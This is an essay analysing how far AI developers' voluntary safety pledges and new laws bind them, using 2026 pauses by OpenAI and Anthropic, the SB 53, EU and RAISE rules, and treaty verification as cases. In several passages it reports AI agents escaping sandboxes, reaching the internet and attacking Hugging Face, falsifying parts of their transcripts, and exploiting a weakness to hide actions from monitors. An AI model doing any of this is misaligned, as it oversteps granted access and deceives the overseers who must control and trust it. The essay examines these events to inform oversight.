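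*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, notes that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also says that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that this was the company's fault. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy says that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Outsiders had relied on what staff told them, but the warning in the policy was a better guide to how firm the commitments were.

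Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
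| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but outsiders can't hold the company to an optional pause. The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

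The policy also makes it harder for managers to use rivals as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic warns that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of the three situations applies. Auditable training records would help most with the second promise, because competitors can trigger it only by proving that their safety measures are strong.

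### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI kept its main promise but attached a competitor clause, a term that loosens a commitment if a rival behaves dangerously. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

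Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but the last condition gives some protection against a downward spiral. Suppose two developers have the same clause, and their safeguards score 80 and 60. The first could drop to 61, but the second couldn't use the first to justify dropping at all. A third developer with a score of 10 would weaken this protection, because both of the others could then fall to 11.

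The condition about overall risk is easier to meet in a world that is already dangerous. Five developers could each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster and call that share negligible, though together they would add about five points. The duty to announce any change is probably the most useful part of the clause, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has announced one.

### The pauses of 2026

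The same framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or seems likely to reach, a Critical level of capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical hacking abilities. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer acting on a written promise when it applied. The Hugging Face attack, in which Astra took no part, had happened less than a month earlier and must have influenced the decision.

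OpenAI stopped or held back other work that summer and autumn:

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning of the newest models, including Astra | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack and Astra's hacking abilities | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
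| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests that found more deception and unauthorised actions | Release cancelled |

Fortune (2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies". It covered the models OpenAI meant to deploy, and OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it went on to do smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Holding back the large run did not delay Astra itself, because that run was for future versions.

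OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large training run it had paused for safety. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggests that people may eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. Despite the recent pause, OpenAI rushed some of the outside checks on Astra. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help with biological weapons, had agreed to five working days with the model and received four. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

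Accounts of the September pause differ on the date of the incident. IT之家 (ITHome) dates it to 20 September and says training stopped for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also gives 11 days and says training resumed on 1 October, which is consistent with 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, 29 days before the restart, which is probably a misprint for 20 September.

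The pause led to real repairs. OpenAI used it to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, some through previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

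Outsiders had little part in deciding whether the repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in their summer pilot, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

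In August, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But by 31 August, Anthropic had also disclosed pausing some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

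Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause was worthwhile for OpenAI partly because it helped keep staff. A company that depends on a small number of researchers could lose more from their resignations than from two weeks without training. But it would have less reason to keep its promise if the staff who care most about it had already left. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, left before the pause.

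### Promises made together

A joint promise should be easier to keep than a unilateral one, because no company falls behind the others that signed it. After the Hugging Face attack, a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a coordinated pace of development. Axios says all the frontier companies signed it together, while Fortune describes the signatories as safety experts who wanted countries to coordinate. The difference matters because a researcher's signature doesn't commit their employer to anything. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. That is a sensible aim, but a developer can easily claim to have met it unless somebody else sets the standards.

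Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed, went further by calling for limits on the rate of progress. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators but made a slowdown conditional on agreement with others. Altman pledged to give assessors employee-like access, but OpenAI's November agreements fell short of that. This is a bad sign for any promise to slow down, which would be much harder to keep. The companies also had a legal reason to keep their support vague, since a firm agreement to slow down could look like a cartel.

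The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a similar pattern earlier in the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and none said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

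These conditions are stricter than the one in developer A's promise to copy developer B, because a single refusal releases every company from its promise. If nine companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only about 13% of the time. A company could get more cooperation by promising to pause briefly whatever its rivals did, and offering to extend the pause for as long as named rivals matched it. It would risk losing a few weeks, but its rivals would have a definite offer to respond to.

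Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September, the most formal joint promise so far. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Neither pledge obliges a developer to slow down or stop, and no court or agency can enforce either.

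The accord could still discourage companies from neglecting audits, because a company that signed in front of the president would be embarrassed if it never appointed an auditor. But it could avoid the embarrassment by choosing a lenient auditor and a narrow scope. The accord also leaves out many competitors, including four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France.

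### Do the pauses show that companies will stop?

In 2026, OpenAI paused on its own while Anthropic said it had no need to, paused again a month later, and cancelled a release. On a generous reading, this refutes the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. A sceptic would point out that OpenAI paused after dangerous incidents, for days or weeks at a time, and decided for itself when to restart.

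Both readings fit most of the facts, because the pauses put OpenAI at little competitive disadvantage. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 8% behind a rival that carried on, or about 13% with the 11 days in September included. OpenAI's real loss was probably smaller, since some of its work continued in August.

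A developer's pause is convincing evidence of commitment only if a less committed developer would probably have carried on, so a pause that gives up little shows little. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer gives equal odds to two views of a developer. On the first, it will stop even if it loses its lead. On the second, it will stop only when it gives up little by stopping. A short pause after an embarrassing incident might have a 90% chance of happening on the first view and 75% on the second, so it would raise the observer's confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 55%. A six-month pause during which a rival took the lead might have a 60% chance on the first view and 5% on the second, so it would raise that confidence from 50% to about 92%.

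By this standard, the slowdown of 7 August is better evidence than the two training pauses, because a rule written in advance triggered it before Astra had caused any known harm. The cancelled release is harder to interpret because it probably also served OpenAI's commercial interests.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- **A stop that a test triggers before any incident.** The developer would have to publish the threshold beforehand and stop when a model crosses it.
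- **A restart that somebody else approves.** If METR or a regulator had checked OpenAI's repairs before 1 October, outsiders would not have to trust the company's judgement that they were sufficient.
- **A pause that continues after a rival gains.** This is the most informative case, because the developer would be keeping its promise at a visible cost.

Anthropic could have gained from OpenAI's pause in August, but it is hard to tell from the public record whether it did. An outsider would need to compare the two companies' models, customers and release dates before and after the pause, and a two-week delay is hard to distinguish from normal variation in release dates. The developers' own training records would be better evidence. If no rival gained, OpenAI's pauses would be weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. They would also show that developers can pause briefly without losing ground to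 rivals, which would undermine the usual excuse for not pausing.

Independent grades are some help in judging a company's general record. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The resulting index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. These were the four companies with the highest grades, which supports scepticism about voluntary promises.

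The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the Hugging Face attack or any of the pauses. The reviewers chose their own weights, and much of their evidence came from the companies' own publications and survey answers. The institute also campaigns for stronger AI safety, though the reviewers explained their judgements in writing. An overall grade is a poor predictor of whether a company will keep a particular promise. Four months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic got the best grade, partly because it publishes more than its competitors.

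## Whether law can bind all competitors

A developer can't withdraw a law the way Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause. A law can require every competitor to run the same checks and punish those that skip them, so that a company doesn't fall behind by complying. It can also give officials a right to evidence. METR read OpenAI's transcripts at OpenAI's invitation, whereas a court can order a company to hand over documents it doesn't want to share.

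### What the main laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and adds safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which, according to MINT Research, requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any developer the Act covers, demand documents, test its models and order it to withdraw a model.

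California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents too, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

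New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's legislature had largely kept stiff fines, but the final version reduced them. Illinois' SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also requires developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028 and publish a summary.

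California also regulates the auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. SB 813 sets criteria for a higher tier of officially recognised auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months.

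Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up the two laws, and is considering placing recognised auditors inside frontier companies.

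The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by having the government license independent assessors and letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

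| | Who is covered | Training and internal use | What developers must show | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Partly: assessments begin during development, but pure research models are largely exempt | Risk assessments, tests, security, serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
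| **California SB 53** | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Partly: summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, test summaries, critical incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Safety framework and incidents | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
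| **Illinois SB 315** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Probably as far as the developer's own framework covers them | Compliance with its safety duties | An independent auditor, with a public summary | Civil penalties |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | Frontier developers, with duties that grow with size | Yes: officials could suspend development | Risk plans, incidents, independent reviews | Licensed assessors and the Commerce Department | Suspension, with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying |

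### Which duties the Hugging Face attack triggered

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No |
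| A catastrophic risk causes harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident) | No: a cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of event, but the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

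KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the result to the law excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But only the last category in the law excludes evaluations, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and some of its agents also falsified parts of their transcripts. OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the incident if this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but a court might disagree.

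Lawmakers chose this narrow definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

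The length of the reporting deadline would also have mattered if the law had covered escapes from a test environment. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents' internet access on 27 June. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, around the time of the main attack, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June, when officials could still have asked OpenAI to stop the tests. But the New York law was not yet in force, and Illinois' governor had signed SB 315 only ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

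Europe's rules may have applied to the attack. Signatories to the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model within five days. Most of the agents ran on research models that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act largely exempts such models. But about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its part in the attack could fall under the rules if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. The AI Office receives these reports in confidence, so the public wouldn't necessarily know if OpenAI had filed one.

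California's reports are also confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. A better rule would require developers to report any escape or unauthorised access to an outside system, even if it happened during a test or hurt no one. Officials could then publish at least a short description once the developer had fixed the flaw. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to add rules to SB 53.

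### California's suit and the federal inquiry

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws that were not written for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He also accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which he called the hack one of 80 known incidents. No court has tested these allegations.

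Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments. He also wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press. The penalty would be $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers as violations, but $200,000 if it counted each of the 80 incidents as one. OpenAI would hardly notice $200,000, so in that case the court order and the lost profits may matter more than the penalty.

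The suit also shows that a legal right to evidence can be hard to use. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, METR's investigators, who read about 1,300 transcripts by invitation, saw far more than a state with legal powers did. A court can force OpenAI to produce more, but litigation takes time. A statute could reduce the delay by listing the training records that developers must keep and letting a regulator inspect them without suing first.

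An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Because the inquiry covers several companies, it partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out for a problem every major lab has. The agency can compel companies to produce documents, but it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek an order against the practice, and then penalties if the company breaks the order.

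### Protection for whistleblowers

Officials can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so they depend partly on employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

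SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who builds graders and notices that a manager has dropped a safety test might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer for reporting that the company broke the law. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protection before passing the bill.

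OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in the autumn shows another limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections. As safety researchers, they may well have qualified for protection, but the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, an employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators, so it wouldn't cover Tomek Korbak's communication with METR.

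It might protect the warnings he says he gave inside the company about losing the ability to monitor agents. If an employee shows that a protected warning probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. To meet that demanding standard, OpenAI would have to explain what the researchers did, which it has not explained publicly. Lawmakers could close the gap by also protecting employees who report to registered auditors.

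### Whether the fines are large enough

A developer profits from skipping a check only if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. For a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the largest fine under the EU rules, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million.

Suppose skipping checks puts this developer three months ahead of its rivals, the lead raises its sales by 20% during those months, and 30% of the extra revenue is profit. It normally sells $5 billion of services in three months, so the lead brings in an extra $1 billion in revenue, of which $300 million is profit. A one-month lead would be worth $100 million in profit on the same assumptions. If the new customers stay for a full year, the three-month lead is worth $1.2 billion in profit.

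| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Deters a $100 million gain? | Deters a $300 million gain? | Deters a $1.2 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | No | No | No |
| 20% | $120 million | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | $360 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100% | $600 million | Yes | Yes | No |

If audits are reasonably good, the fine deters companies from breaking the rules for small gains, but it doesn't deter them when the gain is largest, even if detection is certain. The Commission may also fine a company less than the maximum. California's penalties are much weaker. The state would have to prove 300 violations, at $1 million each, to offset the profit from the three-month lead.

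Suspending a developer's work could deter it better than a fine. Suppose a developer gains a three-month lead by skipping a legal requirement, and the authority then suspends its work for six months, leaving it three months behind. If a three-month lag harms the developer as much as a three-month lead benefits it, the penalty is twice the gain, however large the gain is. Skipping the requirement is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

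The FRONTIER Act would allow suspension only when a catastrophe is imminent. Few officials would have said the alert of 27 June met that standard. Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. One way would be a short suspension for failing to produce a required safety record, which officials could impose without predicting a disaster.

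### The case against these laws

Some critics worry about small companies, because a start-up can't easily afford lawyers and auditors, and heavy rules could protect established developers from competition. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53's thresholds are designed to spare smaller firms. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A company at that threshold would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which costs $300,000 to $600,000. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the federal bill's duties also vary with a developer's size. Small firms therefore have little to fear from these measures, though a later law could lower the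 thresholds.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objects to California creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards are still developing. Developers could end up preparing a different audit for every state. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the state accept a report made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

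A single national law would be simpler, but it could be weaker than the laws it replaced. The federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would override state laws on the risks it covers. It would have developers report critical incidents "involving deployed models", wording that could leave out the unreleased research models behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. California's technology department must now recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can act faster because it can add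 individual models below the threshold on its own.

OpenAI wants national rules based on capability instead. Capability makes sense as a basis for deciding how a developer may release a model, but nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it. A rule that applies during training must be based on something the developer can calculate in advance, such as computing power. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which training runs need records, then add duties if tests find dangerous abilities.

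Another worry is that the largest companies will capture their regulators. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws, and a company can usually influence a rule more easily if it helps write it. California also has a lot to lose by driving developers away. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This hasn't stopped the state from suing OpenAI.

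Developers could capture licensed assessors less visibly, by shopping among them for a lenient one, especially if a good report reduced the developer's liability. Fathom responds that the government could revoke an assessor's licence if its work failed in practice. That would help after a visible failure, but a careless assessor might go years without one. A regulator that assigned assessors to developers would remove the incentive to shop around.

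Many opponents also fear that regulated developers will fall behind foreign rivals. How far they fall behind depends on what the law requires. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that an outside assessment of a training run can take place during the training and need not delay a release. Keeping records would take a developer little time, but a long suspension could let a foreign rival overtake it without breaking any law.

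### Competitors beyond a law's reach

European law can reach some of those rivals, because a Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as an American one. But the Commission's power comes from controlling access to the EU market, so it has little influence over a model that a company trains and uses only in China. American states have even less influence over foreign developers.

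Open-weight models are a problem even when the developer is within a regulator's jurisdiction, because the regulator can fine a company for publishing a model's weights but can't retrieve the copies. Wiener points out that countless open models are already available, many of them from overseas. A government can still refuse to use such models itself, and OpenAI's federal plan would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A purchasing ban might persuade some developers to submit to tests, but it wouldn't affect someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital. Tests before release therefore matter more for open models than for closed ones, which their developers can withdraw later.

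After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November, but neither agreed to limit training.

The incident channel could still be useful. For several days after it was attacked, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, people would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory, a quick and credible explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel requires no inspections, but a government can only explain an incident it knows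 about, so the channel would work better with strong domestic reporting requirements.

### What a treaty would need

A treaty to limit training needs a rule that both sides can check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might ideally require an approved safety case for dangerous development, but experts don't yet understand AI safety well enough to agree on what a good one would contain. Scher and Thiergart therefore use the size of a training run as a substitute. Size is easier to measure, but a size limit misses small runs that add dangerous abilities to a finished model.

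Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Timing a chip's replies to signals from several servers could also show roughly where it is. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret identifying key could send the reply from a different machine.

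Inspectors would have to watch more than the largest sites, because a government could try to hide a training run by dividing it among many data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings. Inspectors could re-run samples of the chips' work only in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Such a data centre would be difficult to build, since each side would suspect equipment the other had supplied.

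The treaty also has to deter cheating, but no court can collect a fine from the United States or China. The main deterrent would be the threat that the other side resumes its own training, perhaps with allies cutting off the cheater's supply of chips. This works only if inspectors detect a violation before the cheater gains a large lead. Monthly inspections would leave much less room for cheating than annual ones but would also expose more of each country's commercial and military work.

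Arms control offers some encouragement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and for 13 years each kept inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in the other country. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips at factory gates, because few factories can make them. Unlike missiles, though, chips have more than one purpose. Those used to answer customers' questions could later be used to train a forbidden model, so an AI treaty would also have to monitor how countries used their chips.

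The missile treaty later failed. In 2014, long after the inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two countries argued until the United States withdrew in 2019. Countries in an AI treaty would have to settle such a dispute much faster, because a training run can finish in a few months.
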